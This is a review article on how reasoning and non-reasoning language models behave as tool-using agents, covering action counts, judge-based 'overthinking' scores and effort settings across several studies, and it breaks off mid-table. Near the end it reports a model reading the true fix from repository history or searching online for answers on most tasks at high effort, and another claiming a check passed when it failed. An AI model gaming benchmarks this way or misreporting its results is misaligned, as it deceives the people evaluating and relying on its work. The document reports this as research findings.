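# Reasoning and non-reasoning models as tool-using agents: how many actions they take and whether they look before they act

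## What is being compared and how it is counted

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file reader, a code editor or a web search, and sees each result before producing its next output. Since 2024, developers have trained many language models to write out long reasoning before they answer. This could plausibly lead an agent to take fewer actions, because the model works things out from the information it already has, or more actions, because it notices more things to check. Researchers have measured how many actions agents take and whether they read the code, data or documents before changing anything. Their results conflict, in good part because the researchers compared and counted different things.

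### The loop and the reasoning inside it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. The harness, meaning the software around the model, sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each prompt includes the whole history, so the model can still see what it has read until the context window (the most text it can process at once) is nearly full and Codex replaces the history with a summary.

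Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's request and the final message. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, also treats a whole tool loop as one turn. Researchers who count turns usually mean one pass through the loop, in which the model produces output and may take one or more actions. An action is one tool call. One turn in Bolin's sense may be forty turns in a research paper.

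A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), to produce a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. OpenAI notes that its recent models can also reason between tool calls. A non-reasoning model answers or acts without a trained reasoning phase, though it may still write some reasoning. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) describe an agent's run as a series of steps, each with a thought, an action and a result. One of their three agents ran on GPT-3.5, an early non-reasoning model. In *Agent Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) base the distinction on training, since a prompt can make an ordinary model reason step by step, whereas a reasoning model has learned to do so without one.

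Two settings complicate the distinction. A reasoning mode is a switch that turns the reasoning phase on or off while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Reasoning effort is a graded setting that controls how much a model reasons before each output; OpenAI's levels run from none to max, though few models accept all of them. (OpenAI also uses "reasoning mode" for something else, a choice between standard and costlier "pro" execution.)

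According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, the effort setting affects how many files the model reads and how much it verifies, as well as how much it reasons. If an agent reads more files at high effort, the developer may have built the setting that way, so we can't conclude that longer reasoning by itself leads to more reading.

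Most leading models of 2026 have an adjustable amount of reasoning, so they don't fall into fixed reasoning and non-reasoning classes. Based on the developers' documentation, the reason appears to be cost and speed. Customers pay for reasoning text as output and wait while the model produces it, and different uses need different amounts. OpenAI suggests no reasoning for a voice assistant and one of the highest levels for a security review, and the same family of models has to serve both. The available settings have changed quickly. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* lists GPT-5.1 as the first OpenAI model to accept an effort of "none", which was also its default, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject that setting. Anthropic does not let users turn thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, and Google Cloud has the same restriction for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Even in Claude models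 with thinking permanently on, the amount varies with the request, and a simple request may get none. Outside researchers can therefore compare effort levels in several of the strongest current models, but they can't compare the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

### Three comparisons

Studies of reasoning versus non-reasoning agents compare two different models, one model before and after reasoning training, or one model with reasoning switched on and off.

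The easiest comparison is between two different models. It shows which agent acts more, or reads more, on a given kind of task, but it can't show that reasoning causes the difference, because the models also differ in size, training data and practice with tools. Even two reasoning models can differ widely in how many actions they take. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs on real software bugs. On 110 shared tasks in the same harness, Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6 actions at high effort and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 at medium effort. Successive versions from one developer also differ. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* says that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often and reasons more than Opus 4.6.

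The models being compared also need to run in the same harness. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing the planning component from a harness cut the median run of Nemotron-3 30B from about 40 turns to 5. After the removal, 69% of that model's runs ended without an edit. The same change lengthened the median run of the much larger Nemotron-3 550B from 74 turns to 108.

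A before-and-after comparison holds the starting model fixed, so it comes closer to isolating what the training added. But there are different kinds of reasoning training, and they may have different effects. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied nine pairs, each a base model and a reasoning model built from it, on mathematics problems. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text, but wherever the reasoning model would have continued differently, an added signal could push the base model toward a particular kind of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. The hybrid recovered about 76% of the performance gap for pairs that used only reinforcement learning, and about 11% for pairs that used distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by another model. Venhoff and colleagues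 infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. Their problems involved no tools, so the result doesn't establish how either kind of training changes an agent, but it is a reason not to assume that a finding about distilled models applies to the others. Base models also make poor agents, so the "before" model is often a version tuned for chat, in which case the two models differ by more than reasoning training.

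Switching reasoning on and off keeps the weights fixed, so it isolates the effect of producing reasoning text during the run. It can't show how a model without reasoning training would behave, because the weights still carry the effects of that training. The switch can also cause faults that have little to do with planning. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5, with thinking off, occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, and that Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a call it needs when the request also requires JSON output. A researcher who counted only actions might record such runs as less active.

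### Counting what an agent does

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent receives the report and the pre-fix code, and must repair the code without seeing the tests that decide the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking existing ones. The reference solutions are small, averaging 13.3 changed lines in 1.20 files according to *SWE-Touch* (2026), compared with 361 lines in 5.44 files for a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Reading little of the code may be enough for a 13-line fix but not for a larger one.

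The simplest measures are the numbers of turns and tool calls, which differ when a model requests several calls in one output. Badertdinov and Golubev count every attempted call except the final submission, including malformed and rejected ones. They measure reading as the share of executed actions that explore the repository, search it or read a file. Test runs are excluded because they execute code. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) counted the actions before the first edit for 19 agents and found that agents that edit later tend to solve more tasks. Badertdinov and Golubev measure waste in two ways. They count consecutive repeated failures, in which an agent immediately repeats a failed action and it fails again. They also count the actions in the unproductive tail, which come after the last successful edit to the project's code or the last passing test, whichever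 is later.

An agent can read a file through a dedicated tool or an ordinary shell command. Claude Opus 4.7 used the dedicated tool for 90.5% of its reads in Claude Code and 5.5% in a generic harness, so counting calls to that tool would miss most of its reads there. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore wrote rules that classify each call by what it does. They tested the rules on 500 actions, against labels that at least five of six language models agreed on, and the rules matched the label for the type of operation 82.4% of the time. The check used no human labels, so it would miss an error common to all six models.

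Fixed rules can't easily capture some qualities, such as whether the files an agent read were relevant to the bug, so researchers give the trajectory (the full record of one run) to another language model to score. Anthropic notes that these judges' scores vary from one occasion to the next and need calibrating against human ratings. Judges can also be far too lenient. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), an untuned Qwen3 model labelled nearly all failed coding runs as successes, and a version trained to tell successes from failures recognised only 64% of the failures. Tests can reveal when a judge is wrong about success, but no test exists to check its scores for caution or hesitation.

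An invented example illustrates the measures. Two agents fix the same bug. Agent A requests three file reads in its first turn, then runs the relevant test, which fails. It makes one edit and runs the test again, then the whole test suite, and both pass. Agent B starts with an edit and runs the test, which fails. It runs the test again without changing anything, makes a second edit and fails the test again, then makes a third edit and passes. Each agent then writes a final message, which adds a turn but no action.

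| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 6 | 8 |
| Tool calls | 7 | 7 |
| Share of actions that only read | 3/7 = 43% | 0/7 = 0% |
| Actions before the first edit | 4 | 0 |
| Consecutive repeated failures | 0 | 1 |
| Unproductive tail | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's score for looking before acting (invented, out of 10) | 9 | 2 |
| Bug fixed | Yes | Yes |

A and B made the same number of tool calls, but B took more turns because A bundled its reads. You can't tell from either count that B changed the code without looking at it first.

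Action counts in real runs can be just as close. On a SWE-bench Verified task with a one-line fix, Mehtiyev and Assunção found that an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and one running GPT-4 in the same harness took 36. The Claude agent made a single edit, verified it several times and solved the task. The GPT-4 agent produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

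A high count can thus mean careful inspection or repeated failure, even when averaged over many runs. For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. Task difficulty could explain this, because agents take more steps on harder tasks and also fail more often on them. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6. But those agents may have succeeded because they had better models.

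Counting actions by type shows where an increase comes from. Badertdinov and Golubev raised the effort of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from low to xhigh, and the average run grew from 31.3 actions to 54.4. Exploration and reading made up 12.7 of the roughly 23 extra actions, while the unproductive tail shrank slightly. File reads rose only from 23% to 25% of all actions, so looking at that share alone would miss most of the extra reading.

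### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Average success, or the pass rate, is the fraction of runs that solve their task. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reports pass rates but has also analysed almost 6,400 transcripts to learn how agents behave and how they fail. An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and the average doesn't show this variation. Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds over several runs of the same task.

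Anthropic defines two measures for repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For an agent with a p = 0.8 chance of success on each run, pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, and pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Pass@k suits a case where someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, while pass^k is more relevant for an agent that works unsupervised.

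The 41% also assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every task. An agent that always solves 80% of its tasks and never solves the rest has the same average success, but its pass^4 is 80%. Distinguishing these two agents requires repeated runs. Mehtiyev and Assunção had one run per task from each agent and acknowledge that they could not measure variation between runs. Badertdinov and Golubev used five runs per task when they compared agents with matching success rates.

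## The 2025 study that found reasoning models thinking instead of acting

In *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), Cuadron, Li and colleagues made an early argument that reasoning makes agents act less. They ran 19 models, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, on SWE-bench Verified in a single harness, the open-source OpenHands. They concluded that reasoning models tend to imagine the results of their actions when they should act and look at the real results. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the solve rates below are out of date. The scoring method has lasted longer, and *ADORA* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, reuses much of the scoring prompt.

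### The claimed trade-off

At each step, an agent can act and see what happens, or reason about what would happen. Cuadron and colleagues call this choice the reasoning-action dilemma. Actions take time, and their results fill the context window. Reasoning can only draw on information the model already has, which may be wrong. If a model mistakenly assumes that a function returns a list, all its reasoning about a bug may rest on that mistake, whereas one test run would expose it. Cuadron and colleagues add that a model's own reasoning can build up in the prompt and overshadow the tool results. In their view, a good agent forms a hypothesis about a failing test and then runs the test.

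The 2025 study defines overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* instead uses the word for redundant reasoning that wastes computation on easy problems, so an agent could overthink in that sense and still check everything it does.

Cuadron and colleagues found three patterns in the records of runs:

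- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and hardly acts. Given a request to add a command-line option, one agent wrote out 20 planning steps, called the approach comprehensive and finished.
- In rogue actions, the agent issues several dependent actions in one output without waiting to see whether the first one worked. One agent edited a file and, in the same output, issued two commands to check the edit.
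- In premature disengagement, the agent stops because it has concluded, without checking, that the job is done or impossible. One agent met an error and immediately gave up, writing that it needed outside help.

Analysis paralysis and premature disengagement both mean the agent takes fewer actions. An agent that takes rogue actions may take as many as any other, but it doesn't see the result of one before taking the next.

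### A score for relying on feedback

Cuadron and colleagues measured these patterns by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the full record of each run and asking it for a score from 0 to 10. In the prompt, a score of 0 to 3 means the agent always interacts with the environment, 4 to 7 means it sometimes relies too much on its own reasoning, and 8 to 10 means it relies on its reasoning completely. Claude isn't told whether the fix worked. The researchers tried to keep the word "overthinking" out of the prompt so that Claude would not apply its own definition, but the answer template still asks for an "overthinking_score".

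The worked examples in the prompt best show what the score measures. An agent that applies the same failing fix three times in a row gets a 0 because it waits for the result each time (the prompt's wording is "Stuck in a loop is good"). An agent gets a 10 if it makes two edits in one output after an error, or if it announces success and finishes without applying its fix.

The score therefore doesn't measure how many actions an agent took or whether it looked before it acted. In the previous section's invented example, Agent A read three files in its first turn, before changing anything. That puts it in the middle band, because the prompt allows only one action per turn and Agent A broke this rule once. Agent B edited the code without reading it and reran a failing test unchanged. It still belongs in the lowest band, a better score than Agent A's, because it waited for every result.

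The one-action rule is also outdated, since some agents now have to request several tool calls at once. In one case from *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for tool use under constraints, the model Seed-2.0-Pro failed after it did not follow an instruction to make its calls in parallel.

OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so the judge saw only the model's actions and visible messages. You can't tell from the score whether o1 reasoned for a long time before a bad decision or hardly reasoned at all.

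Four experts checked the judge by scoring 20 randomly chosen runs by hand. Cuadron and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini, o1 and QwQ, and found a rank correlation of 0.8 between the experts and the judge. With only four models, that means the two rankings matched except for one swapped pair of neighbours, and random rankings would agree at least that well one time in six. The experts also scored much more harshly, with model averages of roughly 3 to 9, compared with roughly 0 to 4 for the judge. These results weakly support the judge's ranking of models, but they don't support reading much into a particular score. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it also graded its own runs.

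### The results

Reasoning models had an average score of 3.505, and non-reasoning models averaged 2.228. In their introduction, Cuadron and colleagues describe the reasoning models' scores as "nearly three times higher", but the ratio of these averages is about 1.6. They call the difference statistically significant, but the table they cite for this contains no p-value. Both averages are low on the scale. The non-reasoning average falls in the band for agents that always interact with the environment, and the reasoning average is just above it.

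Models with higher scores solved fewer tasks. Cuadron and colleagues fitted one line to the reasoning models and another to the non-reasoning models:

| | Change in tasks solved per extra point of score | R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | −7.9 percentage points | 0.892 | below 0.001 |
| Non-reasoning models | −15.9 percentage points | 0.839 | 0.010 |

R² is the share of the variation in solve rates that the line accounts for, so both fits are close. Cuadron and colleagues suspect that the non-reasoning line is steeper because those models were not trained to handle long chains of reasoning. But the plot has only 15 points, and three are o1 under different settings.

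The lines also compare weak models with strong ones. A weak model fails more tasks and may also give up or plan aimlessly more often. If so, the score would track ability and might have nothing to do with reasoning. The study's data on model size suggest this may be the case. In both families that the researchers tested at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the smaller models scored higher, and the researchers suggest that small models struggle to make sense of the environment.

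A second experiment avoids this problem because it compares runs of the same model. One pass of o1 solved 29.1% of tasks for $1,400 at high effort and 21.0% for $400 at low effort. Cuadron and colleagues ran the low-effort version several times on each task and kept the run with the lowest overthinking score.

| Low-effort runs per task | Cost | Solved by the lowest-scoring run | Solved by at least one run |
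|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 21.2% | 21% |
| 2 | $800 | 27.3% | 32% |
| 3 | $1,200 | 30.3% | 38% |
| 4 | $1,600 | 29.3% | 39% |

With two runs, the method came close to the high-effort result for 43% less money. The last column shows what a perfect selector would have achieved. By that measure, the judge captured more than half of the possible gain from a second run. The costs are exact multiples of $400, which suggests they leave out the cost of the judge.

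The selection experiment probably used a small sample, since the percentages in the third column match 21, 27, 30 and 29 solved tasks out of 99. The whole study also had too few runs for every model to attempt all 500 tasks. There were 3,908 runs according to the results section and 4,018 according to the abstract, or a little over 200 per model. If the selection experiment did use 99 tasks, choosing between two runs added six solved tasks.

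The score does seem to pick out bad runs, but that doesn't mean reasoning made them bad. An agent that gives up after its first error will nearly always fail, and a judge can notice that it gave up without knowing how much the model reasoned.

### The exceptions

If reasoning displaces action, the effect should appear when two models differ mainly in their reasoning training, or when the same model does more or less reasoning. Cuadron and colleagues report several of these comparisons, and most show no such effect.

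| Comparison | Main difference | Overthinking scores |
|---|---|---|
| All reasoning and all non-reasoning models | Many things | 3.505 and 2.228 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | Reasoning training | "Comparable" |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B | Reasoning training | 2.28 and 2.31 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5, three sizes each | Training on R1's reasoning | 6.700 and 5.001 |
| o1 at high and at low effort | Amount of reasoning | 2.426 and 2.774 |
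| o1 at high effort, with and without native function calling | How the model calls tools | 1.05 and 2.43 |

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so this pair comes close to a before-and-after comparison. Cuadron and colleagues offer two reasons for the similar scores: R1 is very large, and DeepSeek gave it little reinforcement learning on software engineering. The second reason is hard to square with their general claim. If R1 learned to reason at length and still used feedback as much as V3 did, then learning to reason was not enough to cause overthinking. It also fits poorly with their proposed remedy, which is more reinforcement learning of a selective kind. (Researchers have since trained agents specifically to take more steps.)

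Cuadron and colleagues mention the QwQ result only as evidence that context window size doesn't matter, although they report that both models had the same 32K window. The result shows practically no difference between the reasoning model and the non-reasoning one.

The distilled models are the one exception that favours the original claim. These Qwen2.5 models, which DeepSeek trained further on reasoning written by R1, scored higher than the ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The gap was small at 7 and 14 billion parameters, so most of the overall difference must come from the 32-billion pair. If distillation teaches a model new reasoning steps, as Venhoff and colleagues inferred, it may also pass on a style of long reasoning without teaching the model when to stop and act, though nobody tested this here.

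In the effort comparison, by contrast, o1 relied on feedback slightly more when it reasoned more. Cuadron and colleagues write that low effort gave 35% higher overthinking scores, but the averages in their table differ by 14%. They report the difference as significant, but it is small next to the spread between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 3 at both settings. Even with 500 runs at each setting, an ordinary t-test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The result is therefore poor evidence that reasoning helps an agent use feedback, but it gives no sign that reasoning hinders it.

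The largest change within a single model came from switching o1 to native function calling, not from changing how much it reasoned. With native function calling, a model returns each tool call in a structured format that its developer has trained it to use. Without it, the harness describes the tools in the prompt and extracts commands from the model's ordinary text. The switch raised o1's solve rate from 29.1% to 47.7% and cut its overthinking score from 2.43 to 1.05. The 1.38-point drop is larger than the 1.28-point gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models, and it put o1 well below the non-reasoning average.

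One likely explanation is that a model writing free text can add a second command or an imagined result before the harness interrupts it, which the judge is prompted to penalize. But Cuadron and colleagues warn against crediting function calling with the whole improvement. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a separate benchmark of tool use, switching to function calling only raised o1's score on multi-turn tasks from 36% to 41%.

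The interface could also explain part of the overall gap between the two groups. The study lists three of the nine non-reasoning models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) as supporting native function calling, but only one of the eight reasoning models, o1. The researchers gave every model the same harness, but most of the reasoning models had to use it through plain text.

The study supports a fairly modest claim. Some reasoning models of early 2025 planned without acting, bundled actions that depended on each other or quit early, and runs with these faults tended to fail. Except for the distilled models, the study's closest comparisons don't show that reasoning was the cause. Cuadron and colleagues also based their conclusion on judge scores, so they didn't establish that reasoning models took fewer actions.

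### Two other studies from spring 2025

A month later, *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie et al., 2025) compared three non-reasoning and five reasoning models on nine kinds of task, using a framework called LaRMA. Six of the nine hardly involve an agent, since the model only decides whether a question needs a tool, picks a tool from a list, writes a single call, or works out a plan or its consequences without carrying it out. In the other three, the model acts in a loop to move objects around a simulated house, shop on a simulated website, or look up facts to answer a question. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed in these three, with plan writing for contrast.

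| Model | Writing a plan | Household | Shopping | Fact questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 84 | 71 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 89 | 82 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 95 | 71 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 94 | 84 | 78 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 91 | 89 | 76 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 61 | 78 | 76 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 19 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
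| GLM-Zero (reasoning) | 0 | 29 | 27 | 10 |

The two best reasoning models were far ahead at writing plans, a task that gave them no results to respond to. When they had to act and respond to results, most of their advantage disappeared, though R1 still did best on fact questions. QwQ and GLM-Zero did very badly on all three interactive tasks. Each of these columns covers 55 tasks, so a difference of a few points is only two or three tasks.

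Zhou and colleagues also describe a behavior they call ignoring facts, which is close to the rogue actions in the earlier study. The model writes an action, makes up the environment's reply and continues from there. In the household simulation, the prompt allowed one action per response and told the model not to write observations itself. But QwQ imagined opening a fridge, finding a lettuce, rinsing it and putting it on a counter, all in one response. In the shop, it invented three toothbrushes with prices and bought one. These are the clearest cases from the period of a model imagining results instead of acting. Zhou and colleagues say that reasoning models do this frequently, but they don't give a count. They also used a plain-text format, in which nothing stops a model from writing the environment's replies itself.

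They blame the same habit for another result, which I find less convincing as evidence. When the task was to write a correct tool call, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini both scored 16.22%, while the non-reasoning models scored more than 80%.

Both models also scored exactly 16.22% in a second setup that let them reflect on their failures and try again. Two different models are unlikely to invent data at the same rate twice, so a formatting or grading problem seems more likely.

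Zhou and colleagues also removed the written thoughts that their harness normally prompts for between actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then did better on all three interactive tasks, by 5 to 13 points, but DeepSeek-R1 did worse on all three, by 4 to 7 points. Both models could still use their built-in reasoning, so this tested the effect of the extra written thoughts rather than of reasoning itself.

Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) counted actions in *SciReplicate-Bench*, which neither of the other studies did. They asked agents to reproduce 100 algorithms from language-processing papers published in 2024, writing each one as a function inside the paper's own code repository. They chose recent papers so that models were less likely to have seen the code in training. SWE-bench Verified offers less protection against this because it consists largely of simple fixes to familiar open-source projects,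 as Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* A model that remembers a project can succeed after reading less of it.

The difference in reading was large. These are the average numbers of calls per model over all 100 tasks:

| Action | Reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file in the repository | 25.0 | 210.4 |
| Look up a piece of code | 3.3 | 68.2 |
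| Search the web | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| Query the paper | 56.3 | 244.8 |
| Read a section of the paper | 70.0 | 188.4 |
| Query related papers | 20.0 | 58.0 |

Altogether, the reasoning models made fewer than two lookups per task, while the others made nearly eight. Although the reasoning models looked less before writing code, they compiled it more often, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to repeated attempts to fix syntax errors.

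The lack of reading showed in the reasoning models' code, which used 29% to 38% of the functions that the reference solutions used from elsewhere in the same file. The non-reasoning models' code used 57% to 78% of them. The reasoning models solved 16% to 24% of the tasks, and the non-reasoning models solved 17% to 39%.

This is better evidence of thinking in place of looking than the overthinking scores are, but all three "reasoning models" were o3-mini, at low, medium and high effort. The five non-reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which differ from o3-mini in much more than reasoning, so the study shows that o3-mini read very little but can't show why.

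Some later researchers have switched reasoning on and off in the same model. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases much like those of 2025. With thinking on, one agent did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, while the same agent without thinking called the code tool. Another agent decided that it couldn't access an online document and gave up without searching. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate how thinking can hurt, so the cases don't show how often it does. In *CCTU*, most models did better with thinking on, but the exceptions included Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

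More reasoning can also come with more action. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026), the runs that the researchers classed as over-reasoning used tools more often, without a matching improvement in results. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that in 2026 models, the effect of a higher effort setting on what an agent does depends heavily on the task.

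## One 2026 model with its reasoning switched off, on and up

In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues ran one model, Kimi K3, on the same tasks at four levels of reasoning: None, Low, High and Max. This avoided the problems of comparing different models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and open weights, and was released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026. Of the six models in the study, only Kimi K3 exposed its full reasoning, so the researchers could compare its reasoning text with its tool calls.

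### A controlled comparison with an unofficial setting

Kimi K3 has the same weights at Low and Max, and the researchers gave it the same tasks and tools at both levels, so any difference, apart from chance, must come from the effort setting. Cuadron and colleagues had compared o1 at low and high effort in the same way, but without access to its reasoning.

The None setting is harder to interpret. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 quickstart*, users can't turn the model's thinking off. The company's *Reasoning Effort* documentation page lists only low, high and max, with max as the default. Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they switched the reasoning off, and they may have put the model in a state it was never trained in.

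A model set to None, like any model with its reasoning switched off, also can't stand in for one that never learned to reason at length. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with its earlier reasoning kept in the prompt, so the model learned to use tools while it could refer back to that reasoning.

The tasks came from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, τ²-bench, MCP-Atlas and Claw-Eval. In τ²-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes database records, and has to follow a written policy. The airline and retail tasks count separately, which makes five task sets in total. MCP-Atlas gives the agent open-ended requests and many unfamiliar tools, and the agent first has to find out which ones it needs. It reaches them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Claw-Eval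 also tests general tool use by autonomous agents.

### Deeper steps or more steps

On τ²-bench, the number of turns barely changed as effort rose, although the model wrote more in each run. On SWE-bench Verified, the average number of turns rose with effort. Extra reasoning can therefore lead to more actions, or to more thought between roughly the same number of actions.

The tasks probably explain the difference. Changing a customer's flight takes a fairly fixed series of lookups, questions and updates, while in a code repository there is nearly always another file to read or test to run.

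Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found similar growth in other models. From SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark with larger code changes, they looked at tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved at every effort level. The average run on these tasks grew from 14.7 model calls at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh, though the model didn't need the extra calls to solve them.

Switching reasoning off can lengthen runs too. GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model with an official "none" setting, averaged 5.4 model calls at low effort and 21.5 at none, again on tasks that it solved at every level. The 2025 claim that reasoning replaces action may therefore hold when a model goes from no reasoning to a little, but not from a little to a lot. This reading is tentative because the evidence for the two steps comes from different models, and Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once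 per level.

### What an effort setting controls

Effort settings can govern actions as well as reasoning, and Kimi K3's may do so. Sun and colleagues note that Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 in training for exceeding a token budget, which in agent tasks covered the text of tool calls as well as reasoning. The model may therefore have learned directly to make fewer or shorter calls at low effort. Testing whether reasoning itself leads to more actions would require varying the reasoning budget while keeping the tool-call budget fixed.

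According to Anthropic's current documentation page, *Effort*, a model at lower effort tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one call and start acting without preamble. At higher effort, it may make more calls and explain its plan first. The setting applies to everything the model writes, so it works with thinking on or off. Anthropic also warns that in long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early at low effort. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code adds that a model at lower effort tends to ask the user for context instead of using tokens to find it. None of these pages gives call counts.

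One published count seems to show the opposite. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, at its default setting and at high effort. On 28 tasks that test initiative, the model made 89 tool calls per run at the default setting and 54 at high effort, where it wrote 26% more output. It passed 52% of runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort.

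It isn't clear which setting involved more effort. Kimi K3's default is max. If K3.1 Pro has the same default, "high" was the lower setting, and the drop in tool calls would fit Anthropic's description, but the larger output would be odd. If the default is below high, the model wrote more but made fewer tool calls at the higher setting.

### What the extra reasoning was about

Zeng and colleagues sorted the model's output into eight categories of action. The examples in the table are invented and concern a customer seeking a flight refund.

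| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Understand the task and its constraints | Note that the airline's refund policy applies |
| Plan | Choose an overall approach, not just the next action | Decide to check the booking, then the policy, then the alternatives |
| Retrieve | Look up or read information without changing anything | Open the booking record |
| Interpret | Make sense of what a tool returned | See from the record that the ticket is basic economy |
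| Derive | Draw a conclusion from information already available | Conclude that the ticket isn't refundable, because the policy excludes basic economy |
| Mutate | Create the product itself, such as code, an edit or a final reply | Write the reply to the customer |
| Verify | Check a result before any problem has appeared | Confirm that a change to the booking went through |
| Recover | Respond to something that went wrong | Find out why a lookup failed and try another way |

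Retrieve is the closest match to inspection. Running a test counts as Verify, and responding to a failed test counts as Recover.

The researchers applied these categories separately to the reasoning text and to the visible output (replies and tool calls). The same label means different things in the two places. For example, "Retrieve" marks an actual lookup in the visible output, but in the reasoning it marks text about looking something up, which an agent can write a lot of without opening more files.

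As effort rose, the category that grew most in the reasoning text was Verify on SWE-bench Verified, Retrieve on both τ²-bench sets, and Interpret on MCP-Atlas and Claw-Eval. The share of Derive fell or stayed nearly flat on all five sets. Kimi K3's extra reasoning was increasingly about getting information from the environment, understanding it and checking results against it, which is close to the opposite of what Cuadron and colleagues feared.

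However, these figures are shares, and Kimi K3 wrote 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens at Max as at Low, so Derive's share could halve while its token count more than tripled. Interpret and Derive are also hard to tell apart, since an agent often reads a result and draws its conclusion in the same sentence. The researchers' validation experiments tested their labels for wasted text, not these eight categories.

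The mix of visible actions changed much less with effort. Runs on SWE-bench Verified also got longer, so the agent there seems to have done more of most things, including reading, without making reading a much larger share of its work. Badertdinov and Golubev's counts for Claude Opus 4.8 show a similar pattern.

Other models besides Kimi K3 also check their work more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the steps in runs by eight models on SWE-Bench Pro. All eight verified more at their highest labelled effort level than at their lowest, both on tasks they solved at both levels and on tasks they failed at both. The extra checks sometimes missed important errors. On one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its answer met a numerical limit, but the answer failed the grading program's check of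 that limit. The model's low-effort run passed.

Some of the extra looking was a search for the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained the project's version history, which could include the real fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted network access. The model still tried to find the answer online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh, and its solve rate at that level fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A count of reads would treat opening the finished fix the same as studying the broken code. (Whether an agent uses what it finds is a separate question.)

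### Results and token costs

For Kimi K3, the middle step up in effort brought most of the benefit:

| Change in setting | Success rate | Change in tokens | Share of added tokens spent on tasks with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
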